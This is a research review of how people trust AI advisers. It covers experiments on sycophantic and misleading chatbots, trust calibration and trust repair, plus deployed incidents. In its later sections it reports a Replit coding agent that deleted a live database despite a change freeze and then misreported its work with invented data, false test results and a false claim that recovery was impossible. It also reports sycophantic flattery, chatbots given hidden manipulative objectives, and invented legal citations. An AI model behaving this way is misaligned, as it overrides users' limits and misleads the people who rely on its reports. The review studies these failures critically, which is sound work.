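Sycophancy can also increase without further training on ratings. For *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 replies from real ChatGPT conversations in a warmer style, keeping the content the same. They trained five models on the rewritten replies and compared each with its original version on questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

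The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, depending on the task. Warmth training added 4.9 points on trivia, 5.4 on conspiracy theories, 8.4 on misconceptions and 8.6 on medicine. What the user wrote also mattered:

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by the warm models (points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
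| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a wrong belief | 11.0 |
| The question, a wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The warm models made about 7 points more errors on plain questions and about 11 points more when the question included a wrong belief. By the subtraction above, only about 4 of those 11 points count as added sycophancy, and the rest is a general loss of accuracy. The abstract's figure of 10 to 30 extra points is larger than any of the averages by task, so it probably describes particular models and conditions.

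Warmth seems to be the cause. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, error rates stayed about the same or fell. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. A developer who ran only those tests could miss the problem. Commercial developers use more elaborate training, and the size of the effect in their products is unknown.

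A warm tone is a misleading transparency cue. Users take it as a sign of good intentions, but here the training that made the tone warmer also made the answers less accurate.

### Approval in personal disputes

Cheng and colleagues also ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined they had written one of four Reddit posts. Reddit's community had judged each post's author to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had approved of what the author did. Participants read a reply that either affirmed the author's conduct or agreed with the community, and then wrote to the other person in the dispute. The first experiment also varied whether the reply had a warm or machine-like style, and the second varied whether participants believed it came from a person or an AI.

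In the third experiment, participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with a version of GPT-4o over eight turns. It had hidden instructions to treat their actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite. The table shows how much higher or lower ratings were with approving replies than with disapproving ones. The trust scales run from 0 to 7 and the others from 1 to 7.

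| Rating | Imagined dispute, style varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, source varied (801 people) | Own dispute, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I was in the right" | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's capability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
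| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

All of these differences were statistically significant. In their messages to the other person, 75% of participants who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one. The approving replies were also less likely to mention the other person's perspective.

Participants trusted a reply less when they believed an AI had written it, rating its integrity 1.09 points lower than when they believed a human had. But approval changed their view of the dispute by a similar amount whether they believed the reply came from an AI or a human. They also did not recognise approval as bias. The preprint reports that people described the approving chatbot as "objective" or "fair" about as often as the disapproving one.

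Cheng and colleagues instructed the chatbot to be sycophantic, but they checked that it approved of users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do. A more serious limitation is that disputes have no established right answer. The community's verdict can substitute for one in the imagined cases, but nobody had judged the conflicts in the live chats, so some participants may have been right to feel more justified.

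### Approval compared with neutrality

The experiments also compared approval with disapproval, without a neutral chatbot for comparison. Some of the difference may therefore come from people losing confidence, or trusting a chatbot less, because it criticised them. Cheng and colleagues had considered neutral replies but found that people often read them as approval.

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one, which presented several perspectives without taking a side. After one conversation about a personal situation, 391 people rated the sycophantic chatbot higher for emotional support and for giving them certainty, but not for practical information. In another experiment, 500 people tried unlabeled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, and 54.6% chose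 to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging chatbot more often said it gave the most objective advice.

People therefore prefer sycophancy even when the alternative is neutral rather than critical. The evidence that sycophancy distorts their judgement is weaker. In a further experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not make them blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one. This does not contradict Cheng and colleagues' result, because blaming someone else is different from feeling in the right. But it suggests that their comparison with a disapproving chatbot may overstate the effect of approval alone.

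### When flattery lowers trust

Carro found the opposite effect on trust. She gave 100 people three factual questions, such as the month in which Napoleon died. Half used the standard version of ChatGPT, and the other half used a version instructed to agree with them. Participants gave an initial answer, consulted the chatbot and then gave a final answer. They had to use the chatbot for the first question but could choose whether to use it for the other two.

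Of the 50 people with standard ChatGPT, 47 used it and followed its answer every time, compared with 29 of the 50 with the sycophantic version. Trust ratings rose with the standard version and fell with the sycophantic one, though the fall was significant only among participants who learned the correct answers during the experiment.

These figures are hard to interpret. A sycophantic chatbot repeats the user's own guess, so a participant who kept that guess after consulting it counted as trusting the chatbot. This may explain why, among participants who did not learn the correct answers, 15 of the 16 who followed the chatbot every time called its responses unreliable or inaccurate. Carro also rejected 70 of 170 participants, including those whose sycophantic chatbot had given accurate answers despite its instructions. Only the sycophantic chatbot's group could lose participants for this reason,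 so the two groups may no longer have been comparable.

Several differences in design could explain why sycophancy lowered trust here and raised it in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. Carro's participants wanted a fact, and a chatbot that repeats their guess gives them nothing new. People in a dispute may want support as well as information, and approval gives them support. Carro compared the sycophantic chatbot with one that was free to correct participants, while Cheng and colleagues compared theirs with one that told participants they were in the wrong. The agreement in Carro's experiment was also so exaggerated that many participants noticed it, and Carro could not tell whether they disliked its tone or its content.

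Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, varied a chatbot's tone and content separately. They had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot that either adopted their opinion or kept to a balanced view, and either praised them or used a neutral tone. The table shows how authentic the participants found the chatbot on a seven-point scale.

| | Adopted the user's opinion | Stayed balanced |
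|---|---|---|
| With praise | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral tone | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Agreement made the chatbot seem less authentic when it came with praise and more authentic when it did not, and trust tended to follow perceived authenticity. The contrast between the rows is statistically significant ($p=0.033$), but a rough calculation from the standard errors suggests that the difference within either row could be due to chance. Cheng and colleagues' first experiment provides some support, since a warm, human-like style removed most of the gain in trust in the AI's integrity. On this evidence, obvious flattery may put users on guard, while agreement in a neutral tone is more likely to raise their trust without good reason.

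### Warning labels

If people trust sycophantic assistants because they do not notice the sycophancy, a warning might help. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested this with 2,610 people, using the same kind of live chat about a real conflict. Everyone talked to the sycophantic chatbot. One group saw no label, and the others saw one of three banners throughout the conversation:

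- The basic label stated that the chatbot was an AI and not human.
- The sycophancy label warned that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong".
- The impact label added that such behaviour had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

The basic label had no detectable effect on any measure. The other two labels slightly lowered trust, perceived objectivity and willingness to return. Ibrahim and colleagues report effects as Cohen's $d$, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. The largest effect on trust was a $d$ of −0.18, which would put the average person who saw the label at about the 43rd percentile of those who saw no label.

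To judge whether such changes are large enough to matter, one can compare them with the effect of sycophancy itself. The live-chat experiment by Cheng and colleagues gives each effect in scale points, $\beta$, with an interval from which one can work out its standard error, SE. With about $n=400$ people in each group,

$$d\approx\frac{\beta}{\text{SE}}\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

| Rating | Approving instead of disapproving chatbot | Sycophancy label | Impact label |
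|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in its integrity | +0.27 | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its capability | +0.31 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of returning | +0.31 | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| "I was in the right" | +0.63 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −0.26 | +0.06 | −0.01 |

By this rough comparison, the explicit labels offset about 60% of sycophancy's effect on trust in the chatbot's integrity and about a third of its effect on trust in the chatbot's capability. They offset only about a seventh of its effect on people's belief that they were in the right. That last offset could be due to chance, and even the most favourable end of its 95% interval is less than a third of sycophancy's effect. These proportions combine two experiments, and they are weakened by the lack of a neutral chatbot in the first.

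Labels may still improve judgement slightly, despite this result. Ibrahim and colleagues had decided in advance to treat an effect as negligible only if the interval ruled out an improvement of 0.15 or more. Of the four comparisons between an explicit label and no label on rightness and repair, only the impact label's effect on willingness to repair met that standard. They also cite a 2026 study by Marvel and Ju, in which warning labels did not prevent sycophantic AI from making people overconfident in political discussions.

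### Why lower trust may not change the decision

A label can change how people rate a chatbot without changing how the conversation feels. Neither explicit label reduced participants' sense that the chatbot had understood, validated and cared for them. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may influence people through these feelings, and that people may accept a general warning but assume it applies to others. They cite earlier research which found that flattery between people still affects behaviour when the recipient recognises it as insincere.

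Missing information may be another reason. The approving replies in Cheng and colleagues' experiments were less likely to mention the other person's perspective. A user who trusts the chatbot less can give its reply less weight, but to correct their judgement they would still have to think of the other side themselves or ask someone else.

Calibrated trust is therefore not enough if people do not adjust how much they rely on the AI to match. In Li and colleagues' city-photograph experiment, too, people who learned that an AI was overconfident trusted it less but did not clearly make better decisions.

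The label experiment cannot measure over-reliance directly, because nobody knows which participants were in the wrong. It also recorded only ratings and intentions, straight after the conversation, so it does not show whether anyone later apologised. There is less evidence from questions with a correct answer. Batista and Griffiths' number puzzle is one example, but its users received no warning. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Puppart and Aru in which a short lesson in AI literacy did not reduce over-reliance on ChatGPT's incorrect recommendations.

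## Experiments with people: learning from repeated use

Most people in the experiments above used an AI system only briefly, and many never learned which of its answers were right. Someone who uses the same system for months may notice that it overstates its reliability and learn to discount its claims. Experiments on repeated use try to reproduce this experience in one session, usually by showing participants the right answer after each decision.

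### Correcting a biased confidence score

Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, gave 200 people 50 rounds of practice at judging an AI. In each round, participants watched coloured dots move for one second, then saw which colour the AI chose as the most common and how confident it was. They said whether they thought the AI was right, then immediately found out if it was. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so the confidence score was the only useful clue. The AI was right half the time in all four groups, but the relation between its confidence and accuracy differed between groups. The typical scores below are medians, calculated from the settings used to generate the scores.

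| Group | Typical confidence when right | Typical confidence when wrong | Participants' accuracy, rounds 1–10 | Participants' accuracy, rounds 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

People with the overconfident AI at first judged 62% of its wrong answers to be right. By the last ten rounds this had fallen to 19%, and they still recognised 92% of its right answers. They had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more sceptical. In theory, a user who knows the size of a fixed bias can subtract it, and here people learned the correction from experience.

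The reversed group had to learn that high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong. The confidence scores it saw were as informative as the standard group's, since participants only had to read them in reverse. Yet 44% of this group got 60% or fewer of the last 20 rounds right, compared with less than 15% in the other groups. The share who failed to learn may be slightly higher, because someone who guesses has a 13% chance of exceeding 60%.

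### How one outcome changes trust

Li and Steyvers explain these results with a model in which a person converts the AI's stated confidence $c$ into a perceived chance $v$ that it is right:

$$\ln\frac{v}{1-v}=b+w\,\ln\frac{c}{1-c}$$

Here $b$ is the person's baseline trust and $w$ is their sensitivity to the confidence score. Someone with $b=0$ and $w=1$ takes the score at face value. A higher $b$ means more trust at every level of confidence. If $w$ is zero, the person ignores the score, and if $w$ is negative, they read high confidence as a sign of error.

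After each round the person sees the outcome $g$, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and adjusts both parameters in proportion to their surprise, $g-v$:

$$\begin{aligned}b_{\text{new}}&=b+\alpha_b\,(g-v)\\ w_{\text{new}}&=w+\alpha_w\,(g-v)\,\ln\frac{c}{1-c}\end{aligned}$$

The learning rates $\alpha_b$ and $\alpha_w$, which differ for right and wrong answers, determine how much a single outcome changes the person's trust. Psychologists call this kind of update a Rescorla–Wagner rule and first used it to describe conditioning.

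On average, people began with $b=0.60$ and $w=0.69$. Suppose the overconfident AI states 90% confidence, for which $\ln(0.9/0.1)=2.20$. The right-hand side of the first equation is then $0.60+0.69\times 2.20=2.12$, so the person thinks the AI has an 89% chance of being right. It turns out to be wrong, and the surprise is −0.89. In this group, the learning rates after a wrong answer were 0.46 for baseline trust and 0.05 for sensitivity, so

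$$\begin{aligned}b_{\text{new}}&=0.60-0.46\times 0.89=0.19\\ w_{\text{new}}&=0.69-0.05\times 0.89\times 2.20=0.59\end{aligned}$$

The next time the AI states 90%, the person will put its chance of being right at 82%. If it states 50%, they will put the chance at 55%, down from 65% before the error. After 50 rounds, this group's baseline trust had fallen to −1.9 and its sensitivity had risen to about 2.8. With those values, people put the AI's chance of being right at 13% when it states 50%, and at 99% when it states 90%.

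Wrong answers changed baseline trust more than right ones when the AI was overconfident (a rate of 0.46 against 0.29), but right answers changed it more when the AI was underconfident (0.51 against 0.14). People seem to have learned most from the outcomes that revealed the bias. The model's predictions matched 75% of individual judgements, leaving a good deal of behaviour unexplained.

In the reversed group, participants who learned ended with an average sensitivity of −2.15, and those who did not ended at 0.01. This suggests that those who did not learn had stopped following the confidence score but had not begun to read it in reverse, so they got little use from a signal that contained almost all the information they needed.

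### Advisers that argue their case

A chatbot usually supplies arguments as well as a score. Jones and colleagues, in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people answer 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer, and answered them again. In the first four conversations, a helpful adviser always argued for the right answer, a mixed one did so half the time, and an unhelpful one never did. In the fifth, every adviser argued against the participant's first answer.

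The table shows how often people switched to the adviser's answer in that last conversation. Feedback means participants saw the correct answer after each conversation.

| Experiment | Feedback | Helpful adviser | Mixed adviser | Unhelpful adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: people unsure of their own answer | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: people unsure of their own answer | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
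| 3: people sure of their own answer, and right | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3: people sure of their own answer, and right | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

The third experiment, with 420 people, gives the best evidence because it assigned feedback at random. Without feedback, people followed an adviser 48% of the time after it had been wrong four times in a row and 38% of the time after it had been right four times. This difference could be due to chance.

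In the third experiment, every adviser's last argument was for a wrong answer, so everyone who switched gave up a right one. Among people with a helpful adviser, 38% switched without feedback and 67% with it. Feedback had confirmed that the adviser's record was perfect, and that record misled them. Their trust was not foolish, since 45% of the answers that participants had given with at least 90% confidence were wrong. But they could not tell from four good answers that the fifth would come under different instructions.

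Good track records added little to trust because trust was already high. A fourth experiment, with feedback, used both people and language models as advisers. The experimenters did not tell participants which they had, but 94% of those with a language model judged afterwards that it was an AI. Among participants who disagreed with their adviser in the first conversation, 83% of those with a language model switched to its answer, compared with 50% of those with a person. By the last conversation, the switching rate was 90% for the helpful model, a rise that could be chance, and 55% for the mixed model. Feedback seems to work mainly by reducing trust in poor advisers.

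People without feedback could still resist some falsehoods. During the first four conversations of the third experiment, they switched answers 81% of the time when the adviser argued for the truth and 48% when it argued for a falsehood. But doubting some of the adviser's claims did not lead them to doubt the adviser. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

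Fluent argument made people more likely to follow an unhelpful source. In the third experiment, among participants who received feedback, 6% of those who saw only a one-line recommendation followed an unhelpful source, compared with 21% of those who had a conversation. Across the experiments, a language model that opened with flattery had about 2.5 times the odds of persuading someone who disagreed with it. This is a correlation, because the experimenters did not assign the flattery at random. People who rated themselves as more expert in a subject were no harder to persuade.

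### Error or an instruction to mislead?

After the first experiment, participants rated how often the adviser had been wrong, on a scale from 1 to 7. The averages were 3.0 for the helpful adviser, 4.6 for the mixed one and 5.6 for the unhelpful one, which matched the true order. Participants then rated two explanations for the adviser's false statements: that it had made mistakes, and that someone had instructed it to argue for wrong answers. For the unhelpful adviser, the averages were 5.7 and 5.9, so people had noticed the problem but could not tell which explanation was right. The adviser had been instructed to argue for wrong answers, and the same model could answer the questions correctly without those instructions.

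The adviser's record gave some evidence of intent. An adviser guessing between two options has a 1 in 16 chance of being wrong four times in a row, whereas one instructed to mislead will be wrong every time. Four errors in a row therefore multiply the odds that the adviser was instructed to mislead, rather than guessing, by 16. The evidence is weaker if the alternative is an honest adviser with common misconceptions, because people often got these questions wrong.

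In the second experiment, people who received no feedback thought the unhelpful adviser was *less* likely to have made mistakes than the mixed one. In the third, people without feedback rated unhelpful advisers as more deceptive than helpful ones, but followed both equally often.

Whether an adviser is incompetent or has been told to mislead affects what a user should do next. An adviser that is bad at physics may still give sound cookery advice. But if someone has told it to mislead, the user has to ask what the instruction was for, and accurate answers on other subjects don't show that the adviser is reliable on the subject where misleading the user would serve that purpose.

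### What made learning possible

Li and Steyvers tested people under favourable conditions. Participants saw the truth after every round, the bias never changed, and the clue was a single number. Ordinary use often lacks all three conditions.

Feedback is scarce partly because people tend to consult a chatbot about things they do not know. Jones and colleagues point out that the results of financial or career advice arrive late and depend on much besides the advice, and that some historical or personal questions are never settled. Someone who finds out whether one answer in ten was right would need 500 answers to get the 50 outcomes these participants saw in about nine minutes. Feedback can also be one-sided, because a person who rejects an answer may never learn that it was right. Misplaced distrust may therefore last longer than misplaced trust.

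A real model's bias is also less stable. It varies with question difficulty, as the tests of stated confidence showed, and an update to the model may change it before the user has learned it.

The experiment's confidence scores were also far more informative than those of real models. In the standard, overconfident and underconfident groups, the settings imply an AUROC of about 0.998, where 1 means the scores perfectly separate right answers from wrong ones. The studies that Yona and colleagues reviewed mostly found values between 0.70 and 0.85 for factual questions. At those values, confident errors are common even when the scores have no bias, so users learn much less from a single outcome.

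A simple signal is not enough for people to learn which sources to trust if they get no feedback. In the third conversation experiment, sources gave one-line recommendations, and each had a consistent record. With feedback, 25% of people followed a helpful source and 6% followed an unhelpful one. Without feedback, 19% followed a helpful source and 16% an unhelpful one, a difference that could be due to chance.

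However, Jones and colleagues cite two earlier experiments, by Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) and by Pescetelli and Yeung (2021), in which people judged the quality of advice without being shown the answers. In the first, advisers estimated the dates of historical events, and people could tell from a wildly wrong date that an adviser knew little. In the second, people relied more on advisers who confidently agreed with them. Agreement is a reasonable substitute for feedback if the user is usually right and the adviser reaches its view independently, but it would also lead users to trust a sycophantic system that only repeats their opinions.

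These results also cover only perfect feedback and no feedback, while most real use falls in between. Participants in the conversation experiments had only five short exchanges and earned nothing extra for being right. People with more at stake might check more and learn faster.

### After a run of confident errors

Trust can also fall too far, or stay low after a system has improved. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues studied this in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023), using a betting game of 60 questions. Participants saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence, judged whether the answer was right, and bet up to 10 cents on their judgement before learning the outcome. The questions had fictional premises, so nobody could look up the answers.

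The AI was normally right 70% of the time, with confidence between 45% and 85% on right answers and between 20% and 55% on wrong ones. One group saw only these normal answers. Another saw ten normal answers, then five wrong answers with confidence above 70%, then 45 more normal ones. The first group bet an average of 7 cents, and its judgements were correct 89% of the time, while the second bet an average of 5 cents, and its judgements were correct 78% of the time. After the errors, the second group also earned less per question than the first (4.0 cents against 5.2).

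A further experiment varied the number of confident errors:

| Confident errors | Average bet, up to question 40 | Average bet, after question 40 | Correct judgements, up to question 40 | Correct judgements, after question 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% | 92% |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 87% | 88% |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 84% | 82% |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 86% | 90% |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 80% | 86% |
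| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 72% | 84% |

After five or more errors, people partly relearned how to judge the AI, but their bets hardly recovered. Strictly, the bets measured how sure people were of their own judgement, even when they judged the AI to be wrong, though Dhuliawala and colleagues treat them as a measure of trust in the AI. Low bets may therefore reflect doubt about whether the confidence scores were a useful guide.

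That doubt was reasonable. Before the run of errors, no wrong answer had come with more than 55% confidence, so five wrong answers in a row above 70% were strong evidence that something had changed. Participants could not know whether it would happen again. Their caution lost them money because the experimenters never repeated the errors, but it could have saved them money with a real system that might fail again.

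Five right answers given with very low confidence lowered bets less, but they reduced later earnings almost as much, to 4.2 cents per question. Distrust also spread between subjects. When the confident errors were only in mathematics or only in trivia, bets fell by about 0.9 cents on that subject and 0.5 cents on the other. Distrusting both subjects is sensible if their errors have a common cause, but unhelpful if the system is bad at only one.

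### When a hidden aim comes to light

The AI in the betting game had no aim of its own, so people could not infer one from its errors. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 people seek advice from a language model with a hidden, harmful objective. Some of them used an interface that labelled manipulative messages during the conversation, highlighted the wording, and explained the tactic and the hidden incentive it might serve.

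The beliefs of people who saw these disclosures moved 78% less towards the model's objective. These people also rated the model as less ethical, reliable and well-intentioned, and its advice as more biased. This is much more encouraging than the result for warning labels on sycophantic chatbots, which had little effect on people's view of their own conduct. A likely reason is that the disclosures pointed to particular sentences and named a motive, while the labels warned about a general tendency. However, the two experiments measured different kinds of influence, so the comparison is not conclusive.

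Every participant talked to a manipulative model, so the experiment cannot show whether the interface would also make people reject honest advice. Smith and colleagues warn that poorly calibrated warnings can cause indiscriminate distrust. Outside an experiment, someone would also have to discover the model's hidden aim before an interface could explain it.

The experiment shows that trust fell during the deception, but not whether it later returns. Research on trust between people suggests that recovery may differ after deception and after error. In one experiment, people forgave a partner's honest mistake after a promise to do better, but did not forgive an intentional deception. *Building and Repairing Trust in Chatbots* accordingly separates failures of competence from failures of integrity, such as intentional dishonesty, and failures of benevolence, such as harm through neglect. It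 adds that a failure of competence in one area can also make people doubt a system's integrity. People have trouble telling error from intent, so they may forgive a system that deceived them or condemn one that made a mistake.

### Apologies, explanations and promises

Robotics researchers call attempts to restore trust "trust repair". According to *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), the usual methods are apologies, denials, explanations and promises, and results have been mixed. *When Robots Say No* (2025) reports from earlier work that an apology can help when people attribute an error to incompetence. It also describes a navigation experiment by Bai and Chen, in which a robot departed from a person's directions and then explained why. Trust recovered most when the robot blamed outside circumstances and least when it admitted a failure of integrity. A robot could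 blame outside circumstances whether or not they were the real cause.

*WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) summarises research in which apologies, explanations and promises stopped restoring trust as violations accumulated. A broken promise lowered trust more than a failure that followed a simpler attempt to repair trust, so a chatbot that promises not to repeat an error may lose more trust if it makes another.

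For chatbots, the most favourable evidence concerns self-correction. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), it was the only strategy that corrected an error without damaging the chatbot's credibility, although some participants' trust did not return to its earlier level. Participants took the chatbot's willingness to admit the error as a sign of honesty, and then saw the error as a good-faith mistake. This inference is risky because a system can openly correct small errors and still misreport large ones.

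In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), users generally preferred explanatory apologies to other kinds, but they disagreed about which apology suited a hallucination. The study used a single scripted apology after each error and had no condition without one, so it shows which apologies people prefer but not whether an apology helps them decide when to rely on the chatbot again.

*The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair* warns that if a robot cannot do a task any better than before, effective trust repair will lead people to trust it when they should not. By Bayes' rule, an apology is evidence of improvement only if a system that has improved is more likely to apologise than one that has not. A chatbot that apologises whenever a user complains provides no such evidence, so the user still needs to see how it does on the kind of question it got wrong.

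## Evidence from deployed systems: incidents, usage records and surveys

In the experiments, researchers chose the questions and knew the right answers. Evidence from ordinary use lacks that control, but it comes from people making real decisions. Accounts of incidents can show how a false report misled someone and how it was discovered, but not how often this happens. Usage records show how often people check, defer or interrupt, but rarely whether the system's output was right. Surveys record what people say about their trust and their habits.

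### An update that made ChatGPT flatter its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Users soon reported that the updated model praised almost any idea, and VentureBeat (2025) describes reports that it supported delusions and destructive plans. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

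According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, one of which added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It calls this an early assessment and reports no test that separates the effects of the changes.

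OpenAI had evidence from three sources before the release:

- Its prepared tests generally gave good results, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy.
- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new version.
- Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, though none of them explicitly identified sycophancy.

OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response than to the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision. The trial could not have shown whether the model had become more helpful or only more flattering, because people tend to rate sycophantic replies highly, as they did in Cheng and colleagues' experiments.

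OpenAI also had not announced the update, which it expected to be subtle. Users who had learned over months how much weight to give ChatGPT's approval were not told that it now meant less. The flattery was so obvious that many people complained within days. A milder increase in flattery might have earned similar ratings and fewer complaints. OpenAI has since promised to treat problems such as sycophancy and deception as reasons to block a release.

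### A coding agent's account of a deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, although Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes. The agent had also misreported its work, according to Lemkin's posts, quoted in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025).

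| What the agent gave or told Lemkin | What he found |
|---|---|
| Data and reports on the application | The agent had made some of them up, which hid bugs |
| Results of a software test | They were false |
| A statement that it had destroyed every version of the database and could not restore it | Restoring an earlier version worked |

Lemkin discovered the last error by recovering the data himself. He could have doubted the agent's statement sooner, because Replit's documentation described a rollback feature that also reversed database changes, as The Stack points out. He told Fortune that he would have challenged the agent's claim if he had known what he later learned.

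The agent also admitted to the deletion, calling it "a catastrophic failure on my part", and wrote that it had panicked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion, but the agent's claim that the data were lost for good was false. A user who took the admission as a sign of honesty would have had more reason to believe the false claim and give up on the data. The agent's explanation that it had panicked was also a self-report, and nothing in the public accounts confirms it.

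It is unclear whether any of this was strategic deception. Made-up data that hides a bug could help an agent appear to finish a task. But the false statement about recovery made the agent's mistake look worse than it was, so ignorance of the rollback feature is a more natural explanation. The evidence is limited, because most of it comes from Lemkin's posts and screenshots. According to SFist (2025), Masad offered him a refund and announced that Replit would separate test databases from live ones. That separation limits the damage an agent can do, but it does not make the agent's reports more accurate.

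In SaaStr's *The brutal truth about “vibe coding” your way to production*, Lemkin later described a failure that was harder to notice. An agent had built a company valuation calculator that passed his basic tests but contained a rounding error, which distorted the valuations of deals under $5 million by 37%. Nobody noticed for three weeks because the error appeared only with particular inputs. He also warned readers not to believe agents that claim to have tested their work.

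Newer models still give inaccurate accounts of their work, as GPT-6.1 Astra did in OpenAI's own tests before release. Because these accounts came from internal testing, they do not show how users respond to such inaccuracies.

### Invented cases in court

Lemkin had to test software to discover the agent's errors. Lawyers can check a citation by looking it up, but some have not done so. In the American case *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two lawyers filed a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a decision was real, and ChatGPT had replied that the decision was real and that the others were in the main legal databases. The airline's lawyers could not find the decisions. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

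The lawyer tried to check the citations by asking ChatGPT to confirm them. If a model is likely to confirm its citations whether or not they exist, its confirmation is almost no evidence that they do. He told the court that he had not realised ChatGPT could make up cases. Judges in several countries have since penalised lawyers for filing invented citations, which suggests that professional training and the threat of a penalty do not ensure that people check.

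Courts are unusually good at exposing invented citations because filings are usually public, a cited source either exists or does not, and the opposing side gains by finding a false one. Readers of an internal company report may have no reason to look up its sources.

### Misreports that leave no record

Every incident above is a case that someone discovered and made public. Suppose coding agents make 100 false reports that conceal a deleted database and 10,000 that conceal a small bug. If users discover and publish 80% of the first kind and 2% of the second, the public record will contain 80 deleted databases and 200 small bugs. Deleted databases would then make up 29% of the record but only 1% of the false reports. The record also can't be used to calculate how often agents' reports are false, because it leaves out the accurate reports and the 9,820 false ones that nobody published.

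A rise in reported incidents can mean that systems misreport more often, that more people use them, or that users have become better at noticing errors. A fall is just as ambiguous. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) argues that some failures weaken people's ability to correct errors. If people stop checking because a system usually seems right, they will discover fewer of its errors. The paper is a perspective piece and does not estimate how often this happens.

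### Conversations in which users cede judgement

Usage records avoid part of this problem, because researchers can sample conversations without waiting for complaints. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, they used one language model to remove conversations with little relevance and another to rate the rest for the potential to distort users' beliefs about reality, replace their moral judgements or take over their personal decisions.

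Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health, about 5% of those about society and culture, and less than 1% of those about software development.

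In conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, the most common cause was sycophantic agreement. The next was false precision, in which Claude gave specific answers about things it could not know, such as what another person was thinking. Invention was less common. Most users in these conversations asked for confirmation and built on it, and few checked whether the claims were true. Users who asked for moral verdicts rarely disputed them. Those who asked Claude what to do objected somewhat more often, but were still much more likely to accept its answer.

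Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the potential harm had occurred. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a distorted belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted people because of it. In 0.018%, users had acted against their values, typically by sending a message Claude had drafted, and then regretted it. The researchers think these rates are probably lower bounds, because users may never realise that a belief is false, or may realise it later and not tell the chatbot.

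Errors by the rating model could also push the figures up. Its ratings were within one level of a human's in more than 95% of cases, but one level separates moderate from severe. Even rare mistakes matter when the true rate is very low. If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would account for about two-thirds of the 0.076%. The study is therefore better evidence about which subjects and behaviours carry the most risk than about exact rates.

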